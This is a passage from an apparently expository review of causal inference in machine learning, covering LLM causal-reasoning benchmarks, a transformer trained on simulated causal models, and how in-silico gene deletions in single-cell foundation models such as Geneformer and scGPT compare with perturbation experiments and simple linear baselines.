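| System | Corr2Cause F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20 |
| GPT-4 (2023), one prompt | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025), one prompt | 65 |
| o3-mini (2025), one prompt | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four stages | 80 |
| o3-mini, four stages | 84 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) with an external program | 93 |

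*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested a single prompt that spelled out the PC algorithm and a staged version that gave each step its own prompt: finding which variables are linked, finding the colliders, orienting the remaining arrows, and judging the proposed relation. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) reported that a similar method improved five models, and that the improvement held when the variable names changed.

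The 2026 score comes from *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026), which used a larger set of questions. Roy and Parbhoo's program keeps a probability for each candidate graph and updates it by Bayes' rule after asking the language model what would change if someone set a given variable. Nobody carries out these interventions, so they add no evidence about the world.

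A model that passes this test can apply the rules for inferring causes from correlations, but for many questions the right answer is that the data are not enough to decide.

### Recall on new and renamed variables

Language models can recall familiar causes but remain unreliable on the newer ones that matter for research. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, found that a language model could reproduce every arrow of Asia, a textbook graph about lung disease, from its name and a list of its variables. A method that builds graphs by questioning a language model had an F1 score of 93 on Asia but 54 on an Alzheimer's graph published after the model's training. Part of that gap may reflect the difficulty of the new graph, since the five experts who made it disagreed substantially. Using the model's graph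 as a starting point for the PC algorithm raised the Alzheimer's score to 67. Srivastava and colleagues add that even pure memorisation would help scientists by filling in the known part of a graph.

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another, for every ordered pair in six published graphs. If exposure to a virus causes infection, and infection causes a positive test, then the link from exposure to test is indirect, and a link from test to infection is reversed. The models wrongly accepted 40% of indirect links, 36% of reversed links and 28% of the other wrong pairs. In more than 80% of the indirect and reversed errors, the model's stated confidence was at least 80%. The models seem to learn from text that two things are related more reliably than they learn which causes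 the other or whether the link is direct.

Neutral variable names make it possible to measure how much a model relies on familiar ones. *Caliper* (2026) replaces the variable names in three benchmarks with placeholders and keeps the graph and the probabilities the same, so any drop in accuracy must come from losing the names. *Vernier* (2026) examines whether such drops occur because the model lacks the information or because it holds the information in a misaligned form. Names can supply useful background knowledge, so relying on them is not always a fault, but these benchmark questions are meant to contain everything needed to answer them.

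*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested newer models on invented studies, each with a story written from a hidden causal model, a table of data, and questions that sometimes have no determinate answer. All 12 models identified the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, and results stayed stable when the researchers changed only the story and the variable names. GPT-6 Astra got 96% of questions with discrete answers right in an exam modelled on real datasets and 90% in a harder one. The weakest model scored 59% and 47%.

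The most common reasoning error was claiming that the data determine an effect when they do not. Models usually made this error because the story contained an instrumental variable, which, like the letters to patients, may not reveal the average effect on everyone. Some models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly still answered about half of the unanswerable ones.

### A transformer trained on simulated experiments

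None of these tests can establish what a commercial model read in training. Butkus and Kriegeskorte avoided the problem by writing all the text themselves. They began with causal models of four variables, each following

V_j = w_jj + Σ_(i<j) w_ij × V_i + U_j,

where w_jj is a constant, w_ij is the effect of V_i on V_j, and U_j is random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Each of the ten weights is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 causal models. An arbitrary four-letter code identifies each one.

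They turned these models into two kinds of text. A data string gives the code, up to two variables set to values between −5 and 5, and one noisy sample of the results. An inference string gives the code, one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the exact mean and standard deviation of each variable in the counterfactual case.

Suppose V2 = V1 + U2, where U2 is noise, and in one case V1 was 2 and V2 was 2.3. The noise in that case was 0.3, so if someone had set V1 to −1, V2 would have been −0.7.

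A transformer with 12 layers learned to predict the next symbol in these strings. For 1,000 of the causal models, it saw data strings but never an inference string. Its answers to counterfactual questions about these models had an average error of 0.016 for the mean, compared with 2.24 for always guessing the average. For the models with both kinds of string, the error was 0.017. No training string contained a counterfactual answer about the 1,000 models, so the network cannot have been repeating one. It had learned these models' weights from samples, and Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it combined them with a general method of counterfactual inference. This is a counterexample to the idea that a network trained on prediction can only repeat causal facts.

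The researchers then trained linear probes to read the weights from the activations at the last letter of the code. They used only causal models that had both kinds of string, and tested the probes on 1,000 causal models they had set aside. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. At the best layer, accuracy ranged from 50% for the constant of V4 to 100% for that of V1, with the six possible arrows at 65% to 77%. The network's nearly exact answers imply that it had more information about the weights than these probes could extract.

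They also edited the activations. In their example, V1 has no effect on V2, and they adjusted the third layer until the probe read the weight of that effect as 1. The network's counterfactual predictions then matched the correct answers for a causal model with an added arrow from V1 to V2. So the network was using this representation, as the Othello network used its representation of the board.

### What the interventional strings contributed

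Every causal model came with interventional strings, so the scores alone do not show how much those strings helped. The equations suggest that the network could have learned these simple models without them. Arrows run only from lower-numbered to higher-numbered variables, and there are no hidden common causes. A learner that knows this can recover every weight from observational samples by regressing each variable on the earlier ones. Even a learner that doesn't know the order can infer the direction of the arrows, because all the noise terms have the same variance and effects therefore tend to vary more than their causes, as in the simulations that Reisach and colleagues examined.

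Interventions would still have made learning faster. If someone sets V1 to 4, V2 is 4 higher when the weight of V1's effect on it is 1 than when it is 0, a difference much larger than the noise. In an ordinary sample, V1 differs from its average by only about 0.3, so it takes around 16 samples to estimate that weight with a standard error of 0.25.

Strings that record interventions would have been necessary if the order of the variables and the size of the noise had varied freely from one causal model to the next. In that case, ordinary samples cannot show which of two linearly related Gaussian variables causes the other. The direction can be learned only from a string in which someone sets V1 and V2 changes, or sets V2 and V1 does not. The inference strings gave the network thousands of worked examples of counterfactual reasoning, so it did not have to invent the method, and the simulator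 had already run every experiment.

Success within one family of causal models does not guarantee success outside it. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) shows that transformers trained to predict the next token do not learn to rely only on the causally relevant parts of the preceding text. In its simulated worlds, ordinary training failed on unfamiliar cases regardless of data or model size, but a modified training method succeeded. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), a related study of transformers, found that varied training data, attention and depth were key to good performance.

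Unlike ordinary prose, each string also marked exactly which variables someone had set. Without those marks, a string in which someone set V2 to 3 while V1 stayed near 0 would look like evidence that V1 has no effect on V2. A sentence such as "patients who took the drug recovered faster" may describe a randomised trial or a ward where doctors gave the drug to the healthiest patients, and a model can learn the sentence without learning which one it describes.

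## How gene perturbation is simulated with single-cell models

Single-cell foundation models are large networks pretrained on gene-activity measurements from millions of individual cells. These measurements show which genes were active in a cell at the time, usually when nobody had interfered with the cell beforehand. Unlike text, they contain no statements about what causes what. Researchers edit a gene in the model's input and read the predicted change, which is called in-silico perturbation. Biologists can also switch off a gene in living cells and measure what changes, so they can check causal knowledge read from a model against an experiment.

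### Why genes rise together

A gene's expression is the amount of RNA that a cell makes from it, and that RNA usually serves as the template for a protein. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and raise or lower the expression of other genes, which is called regulation. The Broad Institute's *Artificial intelligence system predicts consequences of disruptions to genetic networks* explains that the affected genes can then change others, some of which act back on the gene that started the process.

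Co-expression is an association in which two genes tend to have high expression in the same cells, and it can occur without either gene controlling the other. Suppose a transcription factor R is active in half of all cells. Genes A and B each have high expression in 90% of the cells where R is active and in 10% of the others, and neither affects the other. B is then high in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cells with high A and in 18% of cells with low A, but silencing A would not change B's expression.

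Cell types produce the same effect on a larger scale. In a sample of heart tissue, the genes for contractile proteins rise and fall together because muscle cells make all of them and blood-vessel cells make few. Measurement also adds associations. Sequencing catches only some of a cell's RNA molecules, and a cell from which it catches more will seem to have higher expression of everything unless someone corrects for this.

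### How Geneformer and scGPT learn

The raw data form a table with a row for each cell, a column for each gene, and a count of RNA molecules in each entry. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that public databases now hold such counts for more than 100 million cells.

*Transfer learning enables predictions in network biology* (Theodoris, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced Geneformer, a model pretrained on 29.9 million human cells from 561 public datasets. Geneformer receives a ranked list of each cell's genes instead of their counts. To make the list, a program divides each gene's count by the cell's total, divides the result by the gene's typical value across the whole collection, and sorts the genes from highest to lowest. A gene that supplies 1% of a cell's RNA but typically supplies 2% scores 0.5, so it ranks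 below a transcription factor that supplies 0.03% but typically supplies 0.01%, which scores 3. The ranking therefore favours genes that distinguish this cell from others over genes that are highly expressed in every cell. During pretraining, the program hides 15% of the genes in each list, and the network learns to predict which gene belongs in each gap.

Haotian Cui and colleagues published scGPT in 2024. *Machine learning to dissect perturbations in complex cellular systems* describes scGPT's training set as more than 33 million cells from 441 studies. The model learns to predict the expression of some genes in a cell from the expression of others.

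Both kinds of training optimize a network to learn which genes go together, without any information on whether anyone had altered a gene in a given cell. Theodoris and colleagues nevertheless wrote that Geneformer had "gained a fundamental understanding of network dynamics", and they based much of that claim on deleting genes from its input.

### Deleting a gene, step by step

Dilated cardiomyopathy is a disease in which the heart enlarges and pumps weakly. A researcher might want to find genes whose loss would make heart muscle cells from patients with this disease more like healthy ones.

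1. Convert each diseased cell into a ranked list of genes.
2. Run the list through Geneformer and extract the cell's embedding, e, a list of numbers that represents the cell. In the original version, e is the average of the embeddings of all the cell's genes and has 256 numbers.
3. Do the same for healthy cells and average their embeddings to get a target, t.
4. Remove one gene from a diseased cell's list, so that every gene below it moves up a place, and run the list again to get a new embedding, e′.
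5. Calculate how far the cell has moved towards the target:

   shift = cos(e′, t) − cos(e, t),

   where cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
6. Average the shift over many cells, repeat for every gene, and rank the genes.

The researcher simulates activating a gene by moving it to the front of the list. If there is no target state, 1 − cos(e, e′) measures how much the deletion changed the cell, regardless of direction.

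Later studies use much the same method with newer versions of the network. *TALDO1 promotes lipid metabolic reprogramming and immunosuppressive microenvironment remodelling in hepatocellular carcinoma*, a study of liver cancer, applied it to 8,417 immune cells, using a version that was pretrained on about 95 million cells and represents each cell as 512 numbers.

The shifts can be tiny. *A ligand-centered framework for γδ T cell activation in colorectal cancer* prioritised genes whose simulated activation moved the cells by more than 0.003, a threshold chosen by trial to reduce noise. Its significance test compares each gene's shift with the shifts from all the other genes. A gene that passes has an unusually strong effect in the network, but real cells may not respond in the same way. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing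 spondylitis* describes the shift as a way to set priorities, "not direct causal proof".

The simulation can use the pretrained model as it is or a fine-tuned copy. A member of the Geneformer team says in the online thread *About silico perturbation* that searching for a transcription factor's targets needs no further training. Searching for disease genes and treatments uses a copy fine-tuned to tell diseased cells from healthy ones. This fine-tuning adds labels for the cells' condition but no measurements of the effects of disabling a gene.

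### What a deletion computes

If a network predicted exactly how often each gene is highly expressed given the rest of a cell's list, deleting gene A from the list would yield predictions for cells with similar lists that lack A. These are conditional predictions, and whether they match the effects of a real knockdown depends on the causal graph.

In the earlier example, R drives both A and B. A transcription factor's activity often depends on chemical changes to the protein, which RNA counts do not measure. If nothing else in the list indicates whether R is active, A is the best available evidence, and deleting A lowers the predicted chance of high B from 82% to 18%. A real knockdown of A would not change B.

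If the other genes in the list do reveal R's activity, deleting A gives the right answer. B is high in 90% of cells with active R whether or not they express A, so the prediction for B does not change. The other genes then serve as the adjustment variables in the back-door formula.

But those other genes can also include ones that the deleted gene affects. Suppose that R raises A, and A raises B, with the same percentages as before at each step. Deleting R from the list leaves A high, so the predicted chance of high B stays at 90%. In a real knockdown of R, A would fall too, and the share of cells with high B would drop from 82% to 18%. The deletion misses the whole effect for the same reason that a model given the patients' fever readings showed no benefit from a treatment that worked by lowering fever.

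The shift towards a healthy state can also be a misleading measure of a treatment target. Failing heart cells may switch on some genes in response to the strain, and these genes would be active mostly in diseased cells. Deleting one of them makes the list look healthier, so the gene scores well as a target even if it was helping the cell to cope.

A deletion could match a real knockdown if several things hold together:

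- The remaining genes reveal every common cause of the deleted gene and the outcome.
- The deleted gene does not act through genes that stay in the list.
- The training data include similar cells that naturally lacked the gene. For a gene that every living cell needs, there are none.
- Absence from the list means the same thing as a knockdown. In the training data a gene may be absent only because sequencing missed its RNA, and many knockdowns reduce a gene's expression without eliminating it.

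Real networks are also far from perfect predictors, and the method outputs a shift between embeddings rather than a predicted expression level. So even under good conditions, it ranks genes for testing, and an experiment is needed to measure the size of the effect.

### Attention as a map of regulation

Instead of deleting genes, researchers can look at the network's attention patterns between genes. The review *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* presents attention in Geneformer and scGPT as a way to infer which genes regulate which. *Geneformer-guided multiomics integration identifies Pbx1 as a network hub* (Kobayashi, Watanuki and colleagues, 2026) likewise interprets attention weights as the strength of regulatory relationships. This has some basis, since Theodoris and colleagues found that, in cells from the aorta's lining, 20% of Geneformer's attention heads attended to transcription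 factors significantly more than to other genes.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, ran a harder test of the idea with data from Perturb-seq, which turns chosen genes down or up and measures the activity of the other genes in each cell. In the main dataset, experimenters used CRISPRi to turn down 2,024 genes, one at a time, in K562 cells, a line derived from a leukaemia patient. For each knocked-down gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention link to it and checked whether the genes that changed in the experiment came near the top. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance. The same test on RPE1 cells, which come from the retina, used many more knockdowns.

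| How the other genes are ranked | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the knocked-down gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Geneformer's attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Each gene's variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Variance, average expression and share of cells with no reading, combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to that combination | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In K562 cells, attention from a network trained on tens of millions of cells did no better than a correlation computed from one dataset. The comparison covers 280 knockdowns, and the variance score comes from a set of 151. In RPE1 cells, attention did better than correlation but still much worse than variance.

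A gene's variance is the same whichever gene the experimenters turn down, so it contains no information about regulation by any particular gene. It still predicts the results because genes whose expression fluctuates a lot also tend to change after almost any disturbance. A method can therefore score well on this test by learning which genes are changeable, and attention seems to have learned some of this. When Kendiukhov compared each gene that had changed with five unchanged genes of similar average expression, variance and detection rate, attention's score fell to 0.609 in K562 cells and 0.568 in RPE1 cells. The remaining signal still added no predictive power to the simple statistics.

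How attention compares with correlation also depends on the experiment. In 77 cases where experimenters increased a gene's expression in K562 cells instead of reducing it, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65. The samples of T cells and neurons had only seven knockdowns each, too few to show much.

Attention still reflects some known biology. Its early layers partly matched a database of proteins that bind to each other, and its late layers matched TRRUST, a database of known links between transcription factors and their targets, with a score of about 0.75 in layer 15. It is less clear how much of the match with TRRUST comes from simple expression statistics. In one K562 analysis, correcting for them removed about 76% of attention's advantage over chance, but elsewhere the study reports that 97% of the signal survived such a correction. Kendiukhov also improved the match by up to 1.85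 times by grouping similar cells and scoring each group separately, since mixing different kinds of cells dilutes links that exist in only one kind. However, matching a database does not show that attention can predict the results of an experiment, and the grouping method does not address prediction.

### Removing the regulatory heads

Attention scores are observational, so Kendiukhov also intervened on Geneformer by switching off attention heads. Some of its 324 heads matched TRRUST much better than others, and Kendiukhov switched off the best-matching ones. Without the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads, the score for predicting K562 knockdowns stayed between 0.701 and 0.704, and none of these scores differed statistically significantly from the intact network's 0.704. Switching off 20 randomly chosen heads lowered the score to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes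 that the supposedly regulatory heads make no causal contribution to the prediction.

The experiment's design may explain part of this result. The intact network's score of 0.704 comes from attention in layer 13. If the scores after removal also came from layer 13, switching off heads in later layers could not have changed them, because later layers cannot affect earlier ones. The heads that match TRRUST best are concentrated in the late layers, while random heads are spread through the whole network, so some of them would feed into layer 13. Switching off all the heads in layer 14 left the score exactly unchanged, as this explanation predicts. The finding that attention adds nothing to simple statistics does not depend on the removals and is much firmer.

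Kendiukhov names other limits. The head removals cover only Geneformer, because scGPT has no convenient way to switch heads off. The experiments show which genes changed after a knockdown, including indirect effects, whereas a regulatory map should show only direct links. No known method recovers true regulation at this scale, so there was no positive control to show that the test would have detected it. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) addresses the lack of known answers by pretraining an scGPT-based model on 8 million artificial cells, though their biology is simpler than that of real cells.

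The choice of cells may matter too. Theodoris and colleagues excluded cancer cells and immortalised cell lines from the original training data because mutations in these cells can alter gene networks. K562 and RPE1 are immortalised lines. If the later version that Kendiukhov tested followed the same rule, it was tested on kinds of cells it had not been trained on, and attention might do better in ordinary tissue. A poor score for attention also does not rule out useful knowledge elsewhere in the network, since most of the weights lie outside the attention heads.

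### Predicted genes in the laboratory

The best evidence for in-silico deletion comes from experiments in which biologists disabled genes that it had picked out. Theodoris and colleagues used the pretrained network, without fine-tuning, to delete genes one at a time from the lists of fetal heart muscle cells. Deleting TEAD4, a transcription factor that they describe as an entirely novel candidate, had one of the 25 largest effects. When they knocked out TEAD4 with CRISPR in small pieces of heart tissue grown from stem cells, the tissue contracted with significantly less force.

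To look for treatments, they also fine-tuned Geneformer on heart cells from 9 people with non-failing hearts, 11 with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and 9 with dilated cardiomyopathy, then used it to search for gene deletions that would move diseased cells towards the healthy state. In the laboratory, they grew heart tissue with a truncated copy of the gene for titin, a large muscle protein. Such truncations are the leading cause of dilated cardiomyopathy and weaken the tissue's contractions. Knocking out either GSN or PLN, two genes the search had identified, significantly strengthened the contractions.

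These are real interventions that gave the predicted results, so they go beyond matching old data. It is harder to say how much the model contributed. Biologists already knew that the protein PLN encodes restrains heart muscle contraction, so removing it was likely to help. The reported knockouts were also all of genes the model ranked highly. Knocking out a similar number of low-ranked genes would show how often the same tissue improves or weakens anyway.

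Theodoris and colleagues also compared deletions with earlier laboratory results. Deleting GATA4, a gene linked to congenital heart disease, changed the embeddings of the genes to which its protein binds more than those of genes it influences indirectly. This agrees with the biology, but a conditional prediction would give the same result, because the genes that carry the indirect effects stay in the list. Deleting GATA4 together with its partner TBX5 had a larger effect on their shared targets than the sum of the effects of deleting each alone. In another test, moving four genes to the front of the lists of skin-type cells shifted those cells towards stem cells. Biologists use the same four genes to turn such cells into stem cells, but stem cells also express some of them strongly, so association could explain the shift.

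Kobayashi and colleagues used a fine-tuned Geneformer to study how blood stem cells age in mice. The network distinguished young from old stem cells with an accuracy of 0.82 for young cells and 0.93 for old ones. They combined it with measurements of DNA accessibility and laboratory screens of transcription factors. Together these pointed to Pbx1, which suppresses red blood cell production by repressing another gene, Gata1. The causal evidence came from the screens, and the network helped the researchers decide where to look.

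### Training on measured perturbations

The other way to improve the predictions is to train the network on experimental results. scGPT's developers have done this from the start, and their tutorial, *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Model for Perturbation Prediction*, fine-tunes the pretrained network on measured perturbations before using it to predict new ones. *Closing the loop* (2025) does something similar for in-silico perturbation. In the usual open-loop procedure, the model suggests genes and a laboratory tests them, but the results are not fed back to the model. The closed-loop version adds perturbation data during fine-tuning and then repeats the simulated perturbations.

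For genes that affect the activation of T cells, a type of immune cell, using experimental data tripled the positive predictive value, which is the share of predicted hits that experiments confirm. The practical benefit of a tripling depends on the starting level. If the value rose from 30% to 90%, most laboratory tests would succeed, but if it rose from 3% to 9%, about ten in every eleven would still fail. Experimental data can also separate rival causal explanations.

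The closed-loop model also predicted treatment targets for RUNX1-familial platelet disorder, a rare inherited blood disease. These were mTOR, the signalling between the proteins CD74 and MIF, and two other pathways. The first two had been proposed before. BioCentury's *Targeting CD74 for familial platelet disorder* (2025), published more than four months before the preprint, reported that blocking CD74, or mTOR signalling downstream of it, could help treat the disease. A review, *Megakaryocyte–Platelet Immunometabolism in Leukemic Niche Remodeling*, describes a study in which targeting CD74 and MIF restored normal platelet production.

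This agreement is encouraging, since the targets probably do matter. But BioCentury's account starts from the observation that patients' blood-forming cells express more CD74 than other people's. A model that compares diseased cells with healthy ones could pick out CD74 from that difference alone, without having learned that CD74 contributes to the disease.

Newer models use far more experimental data. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, fine-tuned a language model on 15,905 measured perturbations and tested some of its suggestions on thyroid cancer cells. Some of the suggested compounds that were absent from its training data made the cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, which helped engineered immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effect varied between cell lines.

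## How simulated gene perturbations compare with experiments

A laboratory that has measured thousands of gene knockdowns can test a model by training it on some of the results and comparing its predictions for the rest with the measurements. Because the measurements come from interventions on living cells, a model that accurately describes undisturbed cells may still predict the effects of knockdowns poorly.

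An error score is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers also score baselines that involve almost no learning. Suppose a gene's expression, on a logarithmic scale, is 2.0 in unperturbed cells, 3.0 when experimenters activate gene A and 2.5 when they activate gene B. Its average expression across all perturbations in the training data is 2.2.

- The no-change baseline predicts 2.0 for every perturbation.
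- The mean baseline predicts 2.2 for every perturbation.
- The additive baseline predicts the result of activating A and B together by adding their separate effects, which gives 3.0 + 2.5 − 2.0 = 3.5.

The no-change and mean baselines make the same prediction whichever gene the experimenters perturb. A model that has learned what individual genes do should beat both.

### Pairs of genes

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tests seven deep-learning models. Five are single-cell foundation models, including Geneformer and scGPT. The other two, GEARS and CPA, learn from perturbation experiments.

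The data came from K562 cells in which experimenters had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The researchers fine-tuned each model on all the single activations and 62 of the pairs, then tested it on the other 62, using five random splits. For Geneformer, they used its in-silico perturbation function and added a regression to convert the edited embeddings into expression levels. The additive baseline used none of the data on pairs.

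All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. The main error measure was the distance between predicted and observed expression across the 1,000 most highly expressed genes, but other measures and gene sets gave the same overall result.

A genetic interaction is a combined effect that differs from the sum of the single effects, so adding single effects cannot predict one. In the example above, the sum is 3.5. A measured value of 2.8 would be a buffering interaction and 4.2 a synergistic one. A value of 1.7 would be an opposite interaction, because expression would fall although each gene alone raises it. Among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions, most of them buffering. They counted a model as predicting an interaction when its prediction differed from the sum by more than a threshold,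 and they tried every threshold.

No model was better at finding interactions than the no-change baseline. That baseline predicts 2.0 where adding the two effects gives 3.5, so it flags an interaction whenever two strong effects should add up. It finds real interactions this way because the combined effect is often smaller than the sum. The baseline can never find synergy. The deep models rarely predicted synergy, and were rarely right when they did.

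Two haemoglobin genes were repeatedly among the strongest predicted interactions. Most of the models had predicted almost no change in their expression, although activating single genes changed it strongly. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT and two other foundation models did not vary across perturbations, and those of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the measurements.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried to be fair to the models. They asked the models' developers to review the code, and when CPA's developers sent a correction that made the results worse, they kept the earlier version. For two models, they wrote the true values of the perturbed genes into the input, which could only have helped. But they limited fine-tuning to three days, which allowed scFoundation only five passes through the data.

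### Genes missing from the training data

The additive baseline needs a measurement of each gene's separate effect, so it cannot help with a gene that nobody has perturbed. Biologists would most like a simulation for exactly these genes. For this test, the researchers used three datasets of knockdowns in K562 and RPE1 cells and a simple linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b.

Each column of Y is the average expression profile after one perturbation, and b is the average over all the training perturbations. Each row of G describes a measured gene with ten numbers, which summarise how its expression varied across the training perturbations. Each row of P describes a perturbed gene, also with ten numbers. Fitting the model means finding W, a 10 × 10 matrix that links the two descriptions. A gene that nobody perturbed still has a row in G, because experimenters measured its expression while perturbing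 other genes. The same ten numbers serve as its row in P.

None of the deep models in this test consistently beat the linear model, or even the mean baseline. scFoundation was left out because it needs measurements of the same genes as in its pretraining data, and CPA was left out because its developers did not intend it for unseen genes.

Earlier papers had reported much better results for some of these models. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues think some of those papers used weak baselines. For instance, the linear model in scGPT's benchmark seems to have predicted no change for every unseen perturbation.

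### Atlas data and perturbation data

To test what pretraining had contributed, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues replaced the linear model's gene descriptions with embeddings from the pretrained networks and fitted W again. The refitted model did at least as well as scGPT and GEARS did with their own output layers. With embeddings from scGPT or scFoundation, it also beat the mean baseline, but it did not consistently beat the linear model that used only the training data.

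The version that consistently beat everything else took its descriptions of the perturbed genes from a knockdown screen in the other cell line (K562 for predictions about RPE1, and RPE1 for predictions about K562). Pretraining on perturbation data reliably improved the predictions, whereas pretraining on cell atlases gave only a small benefit over random embeddings.

This is close to a controlled comparison of observational and interventional data, because the rest of the prediction method stays the same. Nearly all the atlas cells were unperturbed, so even a much larger atlas would not show whether one of two co-expressed genes drives the other, whereas knocking down one of them can. The result is therefore what one would expect from the argument about observational training.

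This is weaker evidence for that argument than it looks, because the model is largely carrying an experimental result from one cell line to another. When it predicts the effect of knocking down a gene in RPE1 cells, the gene's ten numbers summarise what happened when experimenters knocked down the same gene in K562 cells. Consistent with this, its predictions were more accurate for genes that were more similar between the two lines.

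The screen also used the same technique as the test data, while the atlas cells came from many tissues and laboratories. Building the gene descriptions from only the screen's unperturbed control cells would isolate the contribution of the interventions.

A small benefit from atlas data does not have to come from causal information in that data. Genes whose proteins work together often have similar expression patterns, and knocking down one often has much the same effect as knocking down another. An embedding that places an unseen gene near one whose knockdown was measured can therefore lead to a good prediction, but the causal information comes from the measured knockdown.

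Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues point out that they used only four datasets, all from the kind of cell lines that Geneformer's developers excluded from its training. They also kept perturbations that did not change the expression of their target gene and so may have failed.

### Responses that perturbations share

Part of the mean baseline's success comes from how researchers score predictions. Different knockdowns often cause similar responses in a cell, so predicting the shared response scores well whichever gene was the target. Suppose that knocking down gene A or gene B changes the expression of four other genes as follows.

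| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockdown of A | +4 | +2 | −3 | −3 |
| Knockdown of B | +2 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
| Average | +3 | +3 | −3 | −3 |

A common score is the correlation between predicted and measured changes relative to untouched cells. The average row has a correlation of 0.97 with each knockdown, even though it is the same for A and B. If changes are measured relative to the average instead, they are +1 and −1 for A, −1 and +1 for B, and zero elsewhere. The mean baseline then predicts zero everywhere, so it gets no credit.

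Viñas Torné and colleagues developed an evaluation method called Systema. *AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Systema attributes the good scores of simple baselines to systematic differences between perturbed and control cells, and gives more weight to effects specific to each perturbation. *The Delta Gap* (2026) likewise argues that predicting responses is far harder than overall correlation implies.

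Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, simulated 10,000 datasets to find out when the mean baseline does well. The baseline's correlation score rose with the size of the systematic difference between control and perturbed cells. They also identified a problem with average squared error, which counts every gene equally although a typical perturbation changes few of them.

Suppose that a knockdown changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each. Predicting no change gives an average squared error of 20/1,000 = 0.02. A model that predicts all 20 changes, but with random errors of about 0.15 on every gene, has an error of 0.15² = 0.0225. The model scores worse, although predicting no change misses all 20 changes. If the score counted only the 20 changed genes, the errors would be 0.0225 for the model and 1 for predicting no change.

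Training a model to minimise the unweighted error likewise favours predictions close to the average for every perturbation, which researchers call mode collapse. Mejia and colleagues propose weighting each gene by how strongly its response distinguishes one perturbation from the rest. They also propose a scale with the mean baseline at the bottom. For the top, they randomly split the cells that received a perturbation and use one half to predict the other, since no model can be expected to do much better than a repeat of the experiment.

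On this scale the mean baseline drops to zero, and models that make real predictions score above it. Retraining GEARS with the weighted error also reduced mode collapse and improved its performance.

This is a good reply to the finding that deep models did worse than the mean baseline on unseen genes, but it does much less to explain the result for pairs. All seven models did worse than the additive baseline on pairs, and a shared response cannot explain that baseline's success because it predicts something different for every pair.

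### Shuffled genes and copied cells

Some scores do not depend on which genes a model got right. If the true changes in three genes are 2, 0 and 0, and a model predicts 0, 0 and 2, the two lists contain the same values in a different order. Huang and colleagues shuffled the gene labels on real measurements and found that two common measures, the energy distance and the Wasserstein distance, did not change when computed over the values alone.

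They then compared several simple predictors with the mean response of the same training data. The main measure was how often a prediction had the right direction for the 100 genes that changed most. On RPE1 cells, kernel ridge regression beat the mean by 2.31 percentage points (95% interval 1.45 to 3.18), or about two more genes out of 100. There was no gain on K562 cells, and the result for the gene-activation data was too uncertain to show whether there was one.

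The RPE1 gain is small but probably real, since it recurred across several splits of the data. The regression again took the effects from measured knockdowns. Its information about each unseen gene came from a network trained on protein sequences, which provided a measure of similarity between genes.

*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) identifies a fault in how researchers count the genes that a model predicts will change. Many models output one average profile for each perturbation, but the standard software expects individual cells, so researchers usually copy the profile many times. A significance test then compares the copies with the control cells as though each copy were an independent measurement.

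Suppose a predicted expression level is higher than the level in 60 of 100 control cells. For one predicted cell, the standardised test statistic is 0.34, well below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. For 100 copies of the same cell, it is 2.61, well above the threshold, although the prediction is the same. Panagopoulos and colleagues derive a general formula for the factor by which copying multiplies the statistic. The factor is about 7.62 for 100 copies and 100 controls.

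In one study's simulations, 67.1% of 620.9 million combinations of a perturbation and a gene passed the significance threshold. Of these significant predicted changes, 8.7% were smaller than about 7% of the gene's expression. In the real measurements, only about 22% of perturbations significantly changed 1,000 or more genes.

The inflation mattered most for precision, the share of genes on a model's list that really changed. As the lists grew from 50 genes to as many as 4,000, the method with the highest precision changed in 86.7% of comparisons. For the other three scores, the best method changed in at most a third.

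### Simple methods with better information

Panagopoulos and colleagues therefore ranked eight methods and baselines on short gene lists, using six knockdown datasets. The best was a random forest whose inputs were the target gene's entries in the Gene Ontology, a database of what biologists know about each gene's functions. The same kind of forest with embeddings from scFoundation, a pretrained network, came second. So a pretrained network can provide useful gene descriptions, but annotations compiled by people worked better, and some of those annotations were based on experiments.

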